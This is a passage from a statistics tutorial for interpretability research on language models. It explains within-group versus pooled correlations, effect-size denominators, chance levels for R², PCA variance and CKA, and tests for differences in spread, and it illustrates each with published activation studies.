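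These results don't show that the relation within categories is absent. Eight activities are very few, and the Unsafe ones have such similar Elo scores (521 to 740) that they offer almost no variation in preference to predict. Some of the category names, such as Aversive, also describe how unpleasant the activities are. Removing the category averages therefore removes part of the emotional variation that the probes should detect. The split does change what the data support. They show clearly that the probes separate the kinds of activity the model chooses from the kinds it rejects. They give only weak evidence that the probes predict its choice between two activities of the same kind. Thirty or forty activities per category, written to range from pleasant to unpleasant, would test that directly. (The team also steered the model with emotion vectors, which is a separate kind of evidence.)

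Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated the preference test on Llama 3.1 8B and found correlations of 0.70 for "content" and −0.71 for "hostile". These are close to the results for Claude, but Hong used the same 64 activities, which kept the same contrasts between categories. Average Elo ranged from 621 for Misaligned activities to 1,310 for Self-curiosity, and Hong reports no correlations within categories. Of the 171 emotion probes, 139 correlated with Elo at more than 0.3 in either direction. A large contrast between harmful and harmless activities would produce a similar count, because it would include any probe that responds differently to the two kinds of text. The reproduction is good evidence that the pooled pattern is not peculiar to Claude, but it does not show whether the correlations hold within categories.

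### When the relation differs from group to group

Subtracting group averages gives a single within-group correlation, which can be misleading if the relation exists in only some groups. Mehta and Datta (2026) give an example in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*. They ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each question, as an agent that searches for documents and reads them to find the answer. They measured how similar the agent's activations were across the ten runs at its fourth step, and compared this with how much the runs varied in length. Across 94 questions the correlation was −0.35, so run length tended to vary less on questions where the activations were more alike. The correlation strengthened to −0.45 after controlling for accuracy and question difficulty (easy or hard).

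The correlation of −0.45 pools easy and hard questions and describes neither group. On the 50 easy questions, the correlation was −0.57 (confidence interval −0.73 to −0.35) at the layer the study focused on, and about −0.5 to −0.57 across the layers after the embeddings. On the 44 hard questions, it was −0.02 (−0.32 to 0.28), so a modest correlation is still possible there. Finding a significant correlation in one group but not the other isn't enough to show that the groups differ, but a direct test of the difference gives p = 0.003, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Difficulty may not be the cause, because the easy questions also asked for a yes-or-no comparison, while the hard ones needed several rounds of retrieval.

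Mehta and Datta also found that a simpler measure, the overlap between the texts the agent retrieved in different runs, predicted behaviour better than activations did. This overlap correlated with variability at −0.63. When they controlled for it, the correlation for activation similarity went from −0.35 to 0.09, which was not significant. Runs that retrieve the same documents tend to have similar activations and similar lengths, so questions that lead every run to the same documents can produce the whole association.

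A further experiment compared conditions on the same questions. Adding neutral filler text to the agent's context raised the average similarity of its activations from 0.922 to 0.979. Across questions, higher similarity went with lower variability, but with the filler, variability rose from 0.112 to 0.132 (p = 0.07). An instruction to commit to a strategy raised similarity further and reduced variability by 28% compared with the filler. The effect of a change in similarity therefore depends on what caused the change, which cannot be determined from a correlation across questions.

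### Prompts that differ by one word

A researcher can also design prompts that avoid most differences between scenarios. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) compared 46 language models with 142 people on everyday reasoning, such as whether a glass breaks when somebody bumps the table. Their main test had 433 prompts in 11 categories and two question formats. Across the 22 combinations of category and format, average human accuracy correlated at 0.89 with how strongly Gemma-4-12B favoured the right answer.

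The 11 categories covered very different knowledge, from compass directions to spilled water, so the team wrote a second set of prompts with six scenarios and 16 versions of each, changing only the object between versions. In one scenario, some food or drink is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the food or drink gets warmer or colder. People answered correctly 79% of the time for coffee and less than 1% of the time for stew. Across all 96 prompts, the correlation between people and Gemma was 0.40. Part of the drop from 0.89 is due to noise, because averages over many prompts are more stable than results from single prompts. The 0.40 correlation also still includes differences between the six scenarios.

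The next analysis removed those differences. Studdiford and Lupyan had sorted Gemma's attention heads (components that move information between tokens) by replacing a head's activation with its activation on a slightly different prompt and measuring how much the model's answer changed. They called heads content-sensitive if they mattered most when the irrelevant object changed, and abstraction-sensitive if they mattered most when the change altered the correct answer. They then used the heads' activations to predict human accuracy in a regression with a separate term for each scenario, so the heads could only improve the prediction by explaining differences among the 16 versions of a scenario. Content-sensitive heads explained more of this within-scenario variance than abstraction-sensitive heads did, with an advantage in R² of 0.105 to 0.181 depending on how many heads were used.

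This result is much more specific than the 0.89, because the wording, the event and the correct answer are the same throughout a scenario. Its weak point is the cross-validation, which left out one prompt at a time. Two of the scenarios, in which Ali bumps a lamp or a table and an object may break, share 13 of their 16 objects. A prediction for the vase in one scenario could therefore draw on people's answers about the vase in the other. Leaving out an object from every scenario at once would be a stricter test.

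### Which standard deviation goes into an effect size

Cohen's d, a common measure of effect size, divides the difference between two averages by a standard deviation. When data are grouped by scenario, there is more than one standard deviation to choose from. Suppose a warning in the prompt raises the danger score by 0.5 in every scenario. Scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 within each scenario, and the scenario averages have a standard deviation of 2. Dividing by the within-scenario standard deviation gives d = 1.0. The standard deviation of all the scores together is √(0.5² + 2²) = 2.06, which gives d = 0.24.

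Both values are correct, but the d of 1.0 measures the difference within a scenario, while the d of 0.24 measures it across scenarios. If the scores are normally distributed, a response with the warning scores higher than one without it 76% of the time when both come from the same scenario, and 57% of the time when their scenarios are picked at random. The d of 1.0 is the relevant value for a company that monitors a single customer-service template. If the company plans to apply one alarm threshold to all its traffic, the relevant value is 0.24, and the warning will be hard to detect.

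Some papers instead divide by the standard deviation of the differences between scenario averages. With ten responses per condition in each scenario, that is 0.5 × √(2/10) = 0.22, so d becomes 2.2. With a hundred responses, d would be 7.1, although the effect of the warning hasn't changed. Because this version of d grows with the number of responses, it is a poor guide to the size of an effect. If a paper reports d without naming the denominator, readers can't tell which version it used.

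A pooled standard deviation can also be wrong for every group it covers. In the 64-activity data, the pooled within-category standard deviation of Elo scores is 392, but the standard deviation is 63 for Unsafe activities and 707 for Social ones. A 200-point shift is therefore about 0.5 standard deviations by the pooled figure, but about 3.2 for Unsafe activities and 0.3 for Social ones.

Unequal variances can also distort a significance test. The ordinary two-sample t-test assumes that both groups have the same variance. Suppose a researcher compares ten independent prompts whose scores have a standard deviation of 3 with fifty whose scores have a standard deviation of 1. The true standard error of the difference is √(9/10 + 1/50) = 0.96. The fifty less variable prompts dominate the pooled variance, which is about 2.24 and gives a standard error of √(2.24 × (1/10 + 1/50)) = 0.52. A test at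 the 5% level would then find a difference nearly 30% of the time when there is none. If the larger group is the more variable one, the test instead misses real differences. Welch's t-test avoids the problem by using each group's own variance, but it still treats every prompt as independent, so it doesn't correct for prompts that share a scenario.

### Separating the two relations

The simplest remedy, used for the 64 activities above, is to subtract each scenario's average from both quantities and correlate the remainders. The confidence interval has to allow for estimating those averages, so with n items in k scenarios the standard error on the Fisher scale is 1/√(n − k − 2), or 1/√54 for 64 activities in eight categories. Scenarios with a wide spread influence the correlation more, as Social did, so it helps to check whether the result holds without the most variable one.

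A regression can estimate both relations at once by giving each its own slope:

yᵢⱼ = β₀ + β_B x̄ⱼ + β_W(xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ) + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here x̄ⱼ is the average of x in scenario j, and β_B and β_W are the between-scenario and within-scenario slopes. A mixed-effects model with a random intercept and a single slope for x estimates a weighted average of the two. The slope of 0.557 in the regression by Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi described earlier therefore combines differences between the ten models with differences between prompts given to the same model, so it can't show whether changing the prompt would matter.

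Comparing slopes also accounts for the narrower range of Elo scores within a category, which lowers the correlation but not the slope of the probe value on Elo. In the 64-activity data, the blissful probe value rises by 0.0018 per 100 Elo points between categories, but by 0.0008 within categories, or 0.0003 if Social is excluded. The narrower range therefore does not fully explain the weaker relation within categories.

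If the slope may vary, the regression needs a random slope or a separate slope for each group. Studdiford and Lupyan used both in a regression across 42 open models. In their baseline category, where an action moves an object, human accuracy was 5 percentage points higher for each standard deviation increase in a model's preference for the right answer. For compass directions of nearby objects, the slope was about zero, which a single slope for all categories would have hidden. The slopes also varied across models with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so nearly all the models would have a positive slope in the baseline category.

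Matched pairs remove scenario differences before the analysis starts. In the warning example, if a researcher tested one response per scenario and used different scenarios with and without the warning, she would need about 270 scenarios in each condition for 80% power. If she ran every scenario both ways and analysed the differences, about 18 scenarios would be enough, because subtracting removes the variation between scenarios, which has a standard deviation of 2. The saving is smaller if the warning's effect varies a lot between scenarios.

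A scatter plot with one colour and one fitted line per scenario is worth making before any other analysis. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* includes such a plot, in which three fitted lines rise even though the points as a whole trend downward. In the preference data, the same kind of plot shows that the two halves of the Social category are far apart, which can't be seen from the single within-category correlation of 0.35.

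### When the difference between scenarios is the question

Sometimes the relation that matters is the one between scenario averages. For example, a developer deciding which kinds of request need extra safety testing wants to know whether activations are higher on average in the scenarios where the model behaves badly. Centring would remove the differences between these averages. The web page *Ecological Correlation* cites advice from Lubinski and Humphreys that an ecological correlation, which is computed from group averages, is sometimes the proper one to use. The page's example is the effect of smoking on public health, where comparing lung cancer rates across groups can be more useful than data on individual smokers.

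Robinson's paper persuaded many researchers to analyse only individuals. *Revisiting Robinson* (Subramanian, Jones and colleagues, 2009) argues that this is a fallacy too. It reanalyses the 1930 census data with a multilevel model, because a person's chance of being literate may depend on the state they live in as well as on their own characteristics. Researchers studying activations can make the same mistake if they report only a centred correlation. A probe could fail to rank ten versions of the cave-diving prompt and still reliably indicate that a conversation is about something dangerous.

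The choice between pooled and within-scenario correlations should depend on the study's purpose. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) tested whether the geometry of a model's features predicts its accuracy on different topics in different languages. The relation was only weakly negative when pooled over all languages, but often moderate or strong within single languages. The paper bases its conclusions on the within-language results because it aims to predict which topics a model will fail on in a given language. Someone choosing which languages to support would need the between-language relation instead.

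In the preference study, the blissful probe's category averages correlate with Elo at 0.96, with an interval from 0.81 to 0.99 if the eight categories count as independent draws. But the team chose the categories to range from helpful to unsafe rather than drawing them at random, so other properties that follow the same order, such as how harmful an activity is or how likely the model is to refuse it, could correlate with Elo almost as strongly.

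## Claims about variance explained, spread and dimensionality

In the preference study, the correlation of 0.71 between the blissful probe and Elo means that the probe explains 50% of the variance in Elo, since 0.71² is 0.50. Activation studies also claim that a component captures some share of the variance in the activations themselves, or that one condition is more variable than another. Each of these three kinds of claim has its own chance level, and none is enough to show that the network uses the quantity.

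### How much of an outcome the predictors explain

Suppose the danger researcher predicts twelve ratings from projection scores on five directions. R² is one minus the sum of squared prediction errors divided by the sum of squared distances from the average rating. Least squares picks the weights that make the errors on these twelve ratings as small as possible, so it will find some fit even if the directions have nothing to do with danger. After subtracting their average, the ratings can vary in 11 independent ways, and five predictors can match five of them. With p unrelated predictors and n items, the expected R² is therefore

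p/(n − 1)

or 5/11 = 0.45 here.

| Predictors | Items | Expected R² if unrelated | R² needed for p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 12 | 0.91 | Almost 1 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Adjusted R² corrects for this:

1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − p − 1)

The adjustment reduces an R² of 0.45 to zero and an R² of 0.70 to 0.45. Even the R² of 0.70 has a p-value of 0.12, so the adjusted estimate is still imprecise. The formula also accounts only for the predictors in the final regression. If the researcher chose her five directions from hundreds because they fitted these ratings, adjusted R² will still be too high.

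Cross-validated R² measures how well the fitted weights predict new items. The researcher leaves out one activity, fits the regression to the other eleven, predicts the missing rating, and repeats this for all twelve. She then compares her squared errors with those from always guessing the average of the other eleven. With five unrelated, normally distributed predictors, her squared errors will be about 2.25 times as large, for an R² of about −1.25. A negative value means the regression predicts worse than the average does. If she chooses the directions again in each round, without using the left-out rating, the procedure also accounts for her search, but the estimate is still noisy with twelve items.

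### How much of the activations a component captures

Principal component analysis, which produced the valence and arousal axes in the emotion study, first subtracts the average activation from each item's activation. The variance along each component is its eigenvalue, and the component's share of the total variance is that eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. After centring, n items span at most n − 1 dimensions, so 12 prompts give at most 11 components, even if the layer has 4,096 neurons.

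Those 11 components always add up to 100% of the variance, which makes individual shares look large. Twelve random points in thousands of dimensions are almost equally far apart, so each component explains about 1/11 of the variance, or 9%. With 4,096 dimensions, the shares run from about 8% to 10%. With 50 dimensions, chance alignments matter more, and the first component averages about 18%.

In the emotion study, the first component explained 26% of the variance across the 171 emotion vectors and the second explained 15%. If the vectors were independent random points spread equally in all directions (an isotropic null) in several thousand dimensions, the first component would explain less than 1%. The observed shares are far larger, but almost any set of real activations would also easily exceed this null.

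Activations naturally vary much more along some dimensions than others. According to *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026), 2 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions capture 90% of the variance after its third block of layers. Sofroniew and colleagues reduced this unevenness by removing the components that explained half the variance in emotionally neutral text. However, that step can't remove differences that occur only in their emotional stories. For example, angry stories may contain more dialogue than nostalgic ones.

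The other reason is that many of the words are near-synonyms. Suppose the 171 words formed ten groups, with identical vectors inside each group and unrelated directions for different groups. Suppose also that three equal groups held 98 of the words, the same total as the study's three largest groups, and that the other seven were equal in size. The first two components would then capture 22% of the variance each. Variation inside the groups would lower these shares, but they could still be far above 1% without any general axis of pleasantness or intensity.

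The components' match with human ratings is better evidence of what they mean than the share of variance they explain. A more demanding test would run the whole procedure on a simple embedding model, where Sofroniew and colleagues expect similar structure might appear. If that model produced similar shares of variance and a similar valence axis, Claude could still represent valence, but the components would not be evidence of anything more than simple word statistics.

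The percentage of variance explained also depends on which variance is counted as the total. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) ran a similar analysis on average activations for 377 to 463 roles that a model can play. Between 4 and 19 components explained 70% of the variance among these averages, but the same components explained only 19% to 34% of the variance in activations on ordinary chat responses. Likewise, the 26% in the emotion study is a share of the variance among averages over 1,200 stories each, after removing the neutral-text components, rather than a share of all the variance in Claude's activations.

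### Parallel analysis

Parallel analysis, which Horn proposed in 1965, compares each eigenvalue with what the same procedure finds in data without shared structure. In the common version by Buja and Eyuboglu:

1. Shuffle each column of the data separately, so that every neuron keeps its own values but they no longer line up with those of other neurons.
2. Recalculate the eigenvalues, and repeat many times.
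3. Starting from the largest component, keep each one whose real eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the shuffled ones, and stop at the first failure.

An older rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, which is the average eigenvalue when all variables are standardised. Some components always exceed this average by chance. In an analysis of six AI benchmarks, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found a second eigenvalue of 1.49. The older rule would have kept this component, but parallel analysis would have rejected it because the cut-off was 1.92.

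The choice of null model affects how strong a factor looks here too. *GENSTRAT* (2026) measured how strongly 12 models played 50 games and found that the first factor explained 38% of the variance. In a table of that size, independent noise would give the first factor about 18%. The paper instead simulated the estimation error in its own scores, and the first factor's share under that null had a 95th percentile of 33%. The observed 38% was still significant (p = 0.003), but it exceeded 33% by much less than it exceeded 18%. The second factor explained 16%, below the 18% cut-off from a separate null with exactly one real factor.

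Testing the second factor against a null that includes the first is important because a large component can hide smaller ones. Shuffling spreads the large component's variance over the noise and raises the cut-off for the other components. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) notes this weakness and describes methods that remove each accepted component before testing the next.

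Parallel analysis can also give different results for neural networks with identical outputs. Rotating a layer's coordinates and adjusting the neighbouring weights to compensate can leave the outputs and the eigenvalues unchanged, but Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, shows that it changes the eigenvalues of the shuffled data. If all the variance lies along one neuron, shuffling that neuron's values doesn't change its variance, so parallel analysis finds no components. If a rotation spreads the same variance over three neurons, shuffling breaks the correlations between them, and with 40 or more items the analysis finds one component.

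Karasan tested rotations on activations from five small language models. In a version of the procedure that isolated the effect of rotation, 1,141 of 1,200 component counts changed. In the full procedure, the changes were usually small, with a median of 2 when typical counts were near 39. A reference of isotropic noise with the same total variance doesn't depend on the coordinates, but it doesn't preserve each neuron's distribution. Karasan proves that no reference built from the data alone can preserve those distributions, rotate with the coordinates and still remove the correlations between neurons.

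For the emotion vectors, a more relevant null would shuffle the emotion labels among stories on the same topic and recalculate all 171 averages. The comparison should use the eigenvalues rather than their shares of the total variance. Shuffling would make the averages nearly identical, but one direction could still account for a large share of the little variance that remained.

### High variance does not mean high importance

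A component that beats a good null may still have little effect on what the network does. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small network that learned to classify an easy feature and a hard feature of its input, both perfectly on new data. Yet in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. The leading principal components showed clear clusters for the easy feature and almost nothing for the hard one. This gap arose partly because networks tend to learn easy features first, and training on the hard feature first narrowed it.

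The mismatch between variance and importance can be even greater in language models. When *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) kept only the 32 highest-variance directions in GPT-2's final layer, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 29 to 269. In another test, the eight highest-variance directions moved a model's output by 0.12, while eight random directions moved it by 0.56. *Variance Is Not Importance* explains such results by treating a direction's importance as its variance multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it. Principal component analysis measures only the variance. Measuring sensitivity requires an intervention, such as the steering experiments in the emotion study.

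### Estimating the number of dimensions

Researchers often summarise the eigenvalues in one number, the participation ratio:

(Σλ)²/Σλ²

The participation ratio equals D when D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. It is also one divided by the sum of the squared variance shares, so we can bound it for the emotion vectors using the published shares of the first two components, 26% and 15%. Their squares sum to 0.09, so the ratio is at most about 11. No later component can exceed 15%, so the ratio is at least about 6. The vectors therefore vary in clearly more than the two dimensions of valence and arousal.

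With few items, the ratio is too low. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive the approximation

1/estimate ≈ 1/items + 1/neurons + 1/true value

If the true dimensionality is 50 and the layer has thousands of neurons, 50 items give an estimate of about 25. Twelve items give about 9, since centring leaves only 11 degrees of freedom. A study that ran 50 prompts in one condition and 200 in another could therefore report a rise in dimensionality from 25 to 40 when only the number of prompts had changed.

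The bias arises because the denominator, Σλ², can be written as a sum over pairs of items that includes each item paired with itself. These self-pairs match perfectly, which inflates the sum. The correction averages only over pairs of distinct items and, when a study records just a sample of the neurons, over distinct neurons too. In simulations with a true value of 50, the corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over wide ranges in the number of items and neurons. Another test used activations from Llama 3, an open language model, for 483 sentences in each of nine languages. The corrected estimate hardly changed with the number of sentences. With only a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected estimate was far too low, although it still showed dimensionality rising towards the middle layers and then falling.

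An estimate from a small sample is still imprecise after bias correction. With twelve items, the approximation maps an uncorrected estimate of 8.5 to a true value of about 37, and one of 9.5 to about 70.

Measurement noise, by contrast, makes the dimensionality look higher, because the errors point in all directions. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), each vector was a token's average activation over many contexts. The variance behind the errors in these averages differed by a factor of 700 between random seeds, enough to produce false differences in dimensionality. The paper therefore splits the contexts into halves, calculates the averages separately in each and uses only the covariance between the halves, where independent errors cancel on average. The same method would work for emotion vectors, with half the stories in each group.

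### Similarity between two representations

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, measures how similarly two networks represent the same items, even if they have different numbers of neurons. For each network, the researcher centres the activations and makes a table of the dot products between all pairs of items. If Kᵢⱼ and Lᵢⱼ are the entries for items i and j in the two tables, then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ/√(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

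A CKA of 1 means the two tables match apart from scale. Unrelated networks should score 0, but their score is too high because each item's product with itself is positive in both tables. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the average score after randomly re-pairing the items. It is the geometric mean of the two uncorrected participation ratios, divided by the number of items minus one. On twelve prompts, two unrelated networks with a true dimensionality of 50 would each have an uncorrected participation ratio of about 9, so their CKA would be about 9/11, or 0.8.

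The upward bias in centered kernel alignment (CKA) shrinks as the number of items grows relative to the number of features. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) cites a formula for random data that gives a CKA of about 0.5 when both tables have as many features as items, and 0.91 when they have ten times as many features as items. The paper also compares image networks with recordings of people's brains. In the magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings, uncorrected CKA was the same whether the images were matched or shuffled.

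The usual correction, debiased CKA, leaves out each item's product with itself and averages zero when items are paired at random. In the brain data, it gave zero for shuffled images, a small positive score for matched functional MRI data and no alignment for MEG. According to a formula from Shi and colleagues, its standard deviation under random pairing is 0.14 with twelve items and 0.001 with 1,024.

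Debiased CKA can still be too low if a study records only some of the neurons. In *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) simulated two identical representations with 300 dimensions. With 200 neurons sampled from each, their formula predicts a score of 0.40 instead of 1. Their estimator, which corrects for the sampling of both inputs and neurons, recovered values near 1. The bias matters mostly for brain recordings, because a researcher with access to a language model can record every neuron in a layer.

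These corrections affect the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a prominent claim that Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) retested it in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, using 204 pairs of vision and language models and 1,024 captioned images. Larger models have wider layers, which raises the chance level of CKA, and more layers, which raises the best score in a search over layer pairs. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeated the whole search with shuffled captions and rescaled the real scores so that the upper end of the shuffled scores became zero. The correlation between CKA and language-model capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed at about 0.85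 for a measure of whether the two models agree on each item's ten nearest neighbours, because that measure's chance level depends only on the numbers of neighbours and items.

Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on local neighbourhoods but not on overall geometry. Shi and colleagues object that the calibration can remove a real trend. The highest score may come from one pair of layers and the highest chance level from another, so the calibration can subtract too much. Suppose the best score rises from 0.30 in a small model to 0.36 in a large one, while the threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.20. The rescaled score, (score − threshold)/(1 − threshold), then falls from 0.22 to 0.20.

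Calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85 in the LLaMA-1 family, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 in Pythia. LLaMA-1 had only three model sizes, so no trend in it could reach a p-value below 1/6. Trends in debiased CKA, which has the same chance level at every layer, moved by at most 0.06 in all four families tested. Normalising the activations differently also changed the trend at the middle layer of another family, BLOOMZ, from 0.70 to −1.00. Shi and colleagues therefore consider convergence in overall geometry an open question, which seems right given how much the answer depends on the analysis.

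### Whether one condition is more variable than another

Suppose the danger researcher finds that projection scores vary more for prompts with a warning than for prompts without one. Standard deviations estimated from small samples are imprecise. With twelve independent, normally distributed scores, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from 0.71 to 1.70 times the estimate. The F test compares two conditions by dividing the larger variance by the smaller.

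| Items per condition | 95% interval for a standard deviation | Variance ratio needed for p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.66 to 2.04 times the estimate | 5.0 |
| 12 | 0.71 to 1.70 | 3.5 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.34 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.88 to 1.16 | 1.5 |

With eight items per condition, a test for a difference in spread is significant only if one sample standard deviation is more than twice the other. If the true standard deviation is twice as large in one condition, the test detects the difference only about 40% of the time. Detecting a true standard deviation 1.5 times as large with 80% power takes about 50 items per condition.

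The F test also depends heavily on normality, because a few extreme scores can dominate a variance. In the original danger study, leaving out the bomb reduces the variance from 0.53 to 0.19. If scores in both conditions follow a t distribution with six degrees of freedom, a nominal 5% F test gives a false positive more than 20% of the time in large samples. Adding items doesn't fix this, because the test's formula for sampling error is wrong at any sample size.

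Levene's test is less sensitive to extreme scores. It replaces each score with its absolute distance from the condition's average, then tests whether the typical distance differs between conditions. The Brown–Forsythe version uses the median instead, which works better for skewed data. Some power is lost when the scores are normal, and with eight items per condition the median version can miss large differences. Both versions assume independent scores. If the same prompts appear with and without the warning, the researcher can instead correlate the sum of each prompt's two scores with their difference. This correlation is zero when the variances are equal, so testing it (the Pitman–Morgan test) compares the spreads while accounting for the pairing. The test works best with normal data.

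A difference in spread may reflect only a difference in scale. If every score doubles, the standard deviation doubles along with the average. For scores that are always positive, comparing the spread of their logarithms removes this effect.

A non-significant result doesn't show that the spreads are equal. If two conditions with eight items each have exactly the same sample variance, the 95% interval for the ratio of their true standard deviations runs from 0.45 to 2.2. To support a claim of equal spread, the researcher has to decide beforehand which differences are too small to matter, and then show that the interval excludes any larger difference. If she accepts ratios from 0.8 to 1.25 and uses the 90% interval that is standard for such tests, she needs about 175 items per condition for an 80% chance of success when the true spreads are equal.

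## From an average result to a single prompt, component or model

The spread among items also determines how well their average describes any one of them. Collecting more prompts makes the average more precise but doesn't reduce the spread among prompts.

### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

In the danger study, the eight projection scores averaged 1.0, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.39 to 1.61. This interval is for the average over all activities of the same kind. A prediction interval is for the score of one new activity, so it has to allow for the variation among activities as well as the uncertainty in the average:

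average ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores (0.73) and t is the multiplier for small samples (2.36 for eight items). The prediction interval runs from −0.83 to 2.83, three times as wide as the confidence interval. With 800 activities and the same standard deviation, the confidence interval would run from 0.95 to 1.05, while the prediction interval would still run from −0.43 to 2.43. The prediction interval also depends more on the scores being normally distributed, because the average of a large sample is usually close to normal even when the individual scores are not.

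Correlations have the same limitation. If a researcher predicts ratings from scores with a straight line, the standard deviation of her errors is √(1 − r²) times that of the ratings. At r = 0.70 that is 71%, so knowing the score reduces the standard deviation of her errors by less than a third. She could also guess which of two random items has the higher rating by choosing the one with the higher score. If scores and ratings are jointly normal, she will be right with probability ½ + arcsin(r)/π, which is 75% at r = 0.70.

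| Correlation | Standard deviation left after prediction | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 95% | 60% |
| 0.50 | 87% | 67% |
| 0.70 | 71% | 75% |
| 0.90 | 44% | 86% |
| 0.95 | 31% | 90% |

These figures assume that she knows the line exactly. In the danger study, where r was 0.74, the fitted line predicts a rating of 4.5 for a new activity with a score of 1.0. The line was fitted to only eight activities, and the 95% prediction interval runs from about 0 to 9 on a scale that ends at 10.

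In the emotion study, the blissful probe had a correlation of 0.71 with Elo. Under the same normal assumption, it would rank about 75% of random pairs of activities correctly. For two activities in the same category, where the correlation was 0.35, that falls to about 61%. Without the Social category it is about 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

### Relations across people and within one person

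In 2004 the psychologist Peter Molenaar argued that results about differences between people carry over to what happens within one person only if everyone follows the same statistical process and that process stays stable over time. Psychologists call such a process ergodic. People differ from one another, and they also learn and age, so most of what psychologists study probably fails at least one of these conditions. The ecological fallacy is the similar mistake of applying results about groups to individuals.

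Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus tested the point in 2018 on six samples of people with repeated measurements. According to *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science*, they found that variance was up to four times larger within individuals than within groups. Across people, more fear always went with more avoidance. Within individuals, the relation varied much more, and a few people were more likely to approach a situation when afraid. Molenaar and Campbell similarly found that the number of factors underlying answers to personality questionnaires varied from person to person.

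An average can also differ from what is true of most people. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* gives the example of cortisol, a stress hormone that is higher on average in people with mood disorders. When researchers followed 30 individuals over time, the relation between mood and cortisol varied greatly from person to person. In *Statements About the Pervasiveness of Behavior Require Data*, Speelman and McGann (2020) therefore want researchers to report how many individuals show an effect. The count of 18 positive reasoning traces out of 20 is an example of such a report. These counts can still mislead, because an effect estimated from few measurements of an individual can have the wrong sign by chance.

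In an activation study, what corresponds to a person depends on the claim. If a researcher finds that prompts about more dangerous activities have higher projection scores, each prompt corresponds to a person, and twenty sampled replies to one cave-diving prompt are repeated measurements. The finding doesn't establish whether, among those twenty replies, the ones with higher scores contain stronger warnings. For a claim about what one attention head does, the head corresponds to the person and the inputs are the measurements. For a claim about language models in general, each model corresponds to a person.

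The analogy with psychology is imperfect, but the differences mostly help the researcher. A network with fixed weights doesn't age or remember earlier tests, so she can run a prompt, change one word and run it again from the same starting point, which a psychologist can't do with a person. She can therefore measure many within-prompt relations directly instead of inferring them from differences between prompts. However, she has to choose how to vary a prompt, such as by rewording it or sampling more replies, because it doesn't vary by itself as a person's mood does. The answer may depend on her choice. Stability over time becomes a problem again in a long conversation, because each new turn changes the text the model is processing.

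### The effect of one connection on one input

Researchers call the set of parts of a network that produce a behaviour a circuit, and usually describe it as a list of connections, or edges, between attention heads and other components. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux et al., 2026), which found large variation in the effects of edges in GPT-2 small, also measured how this variation affects circuits.

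The effect of an edge is the change in the output when the edge takes its value from an altered input. In the indirect object identification task, the original input might be "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary", and the altered input might change the names.

The standard deviation of the exact effects was often about half their mean. If the effects are roughly normal, an edge with that much variation has an effect between zero and twice its average on about 95% of inputs, and an effect of the opposite sign on about 2%.

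Exact calculation takes a separate run for every edge and input, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. Most researchers therefore use edge attribution patching, which estimates each edge's effect by multiplying the change in its value by the gradient (how steeply the output responds to small changes in that value). This treats the network as linear near the input. The standard deviation of these approximate scores often exceeded their mean. When the two are equal, about 16% of scores have the wrong sign, and it takes 100 inputs instead of 25 to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the mean. The approximate scores were also lower on average than the exact ones, and using more inputs can't correct that.

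### Circuits from resampled data

To find a circuit, a researcher averages each edge's score over a dataset and keeps the edges that pass a selection rule. A small change in an average can change whether an edge is kept. Méloux and colleagues measured how often this happens by drawing 100 bootstrap samples from each dataset and repeating the search on each sample. They compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

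The other two tasks were choosing a verb form that agrees with its subject and completing a year so that it comes after an earlier one. The average Jaccard index between bootstrapped circuits was:

| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Later year | Not listed | 0.42 | 0.33 |

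The index averaged 0.561 overall. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their edges. The perfect score for GPT-2 small is less impressive than it looks because its circuit appears to have had only one edge. Without GPT-2 small, the average falls to 0.50.

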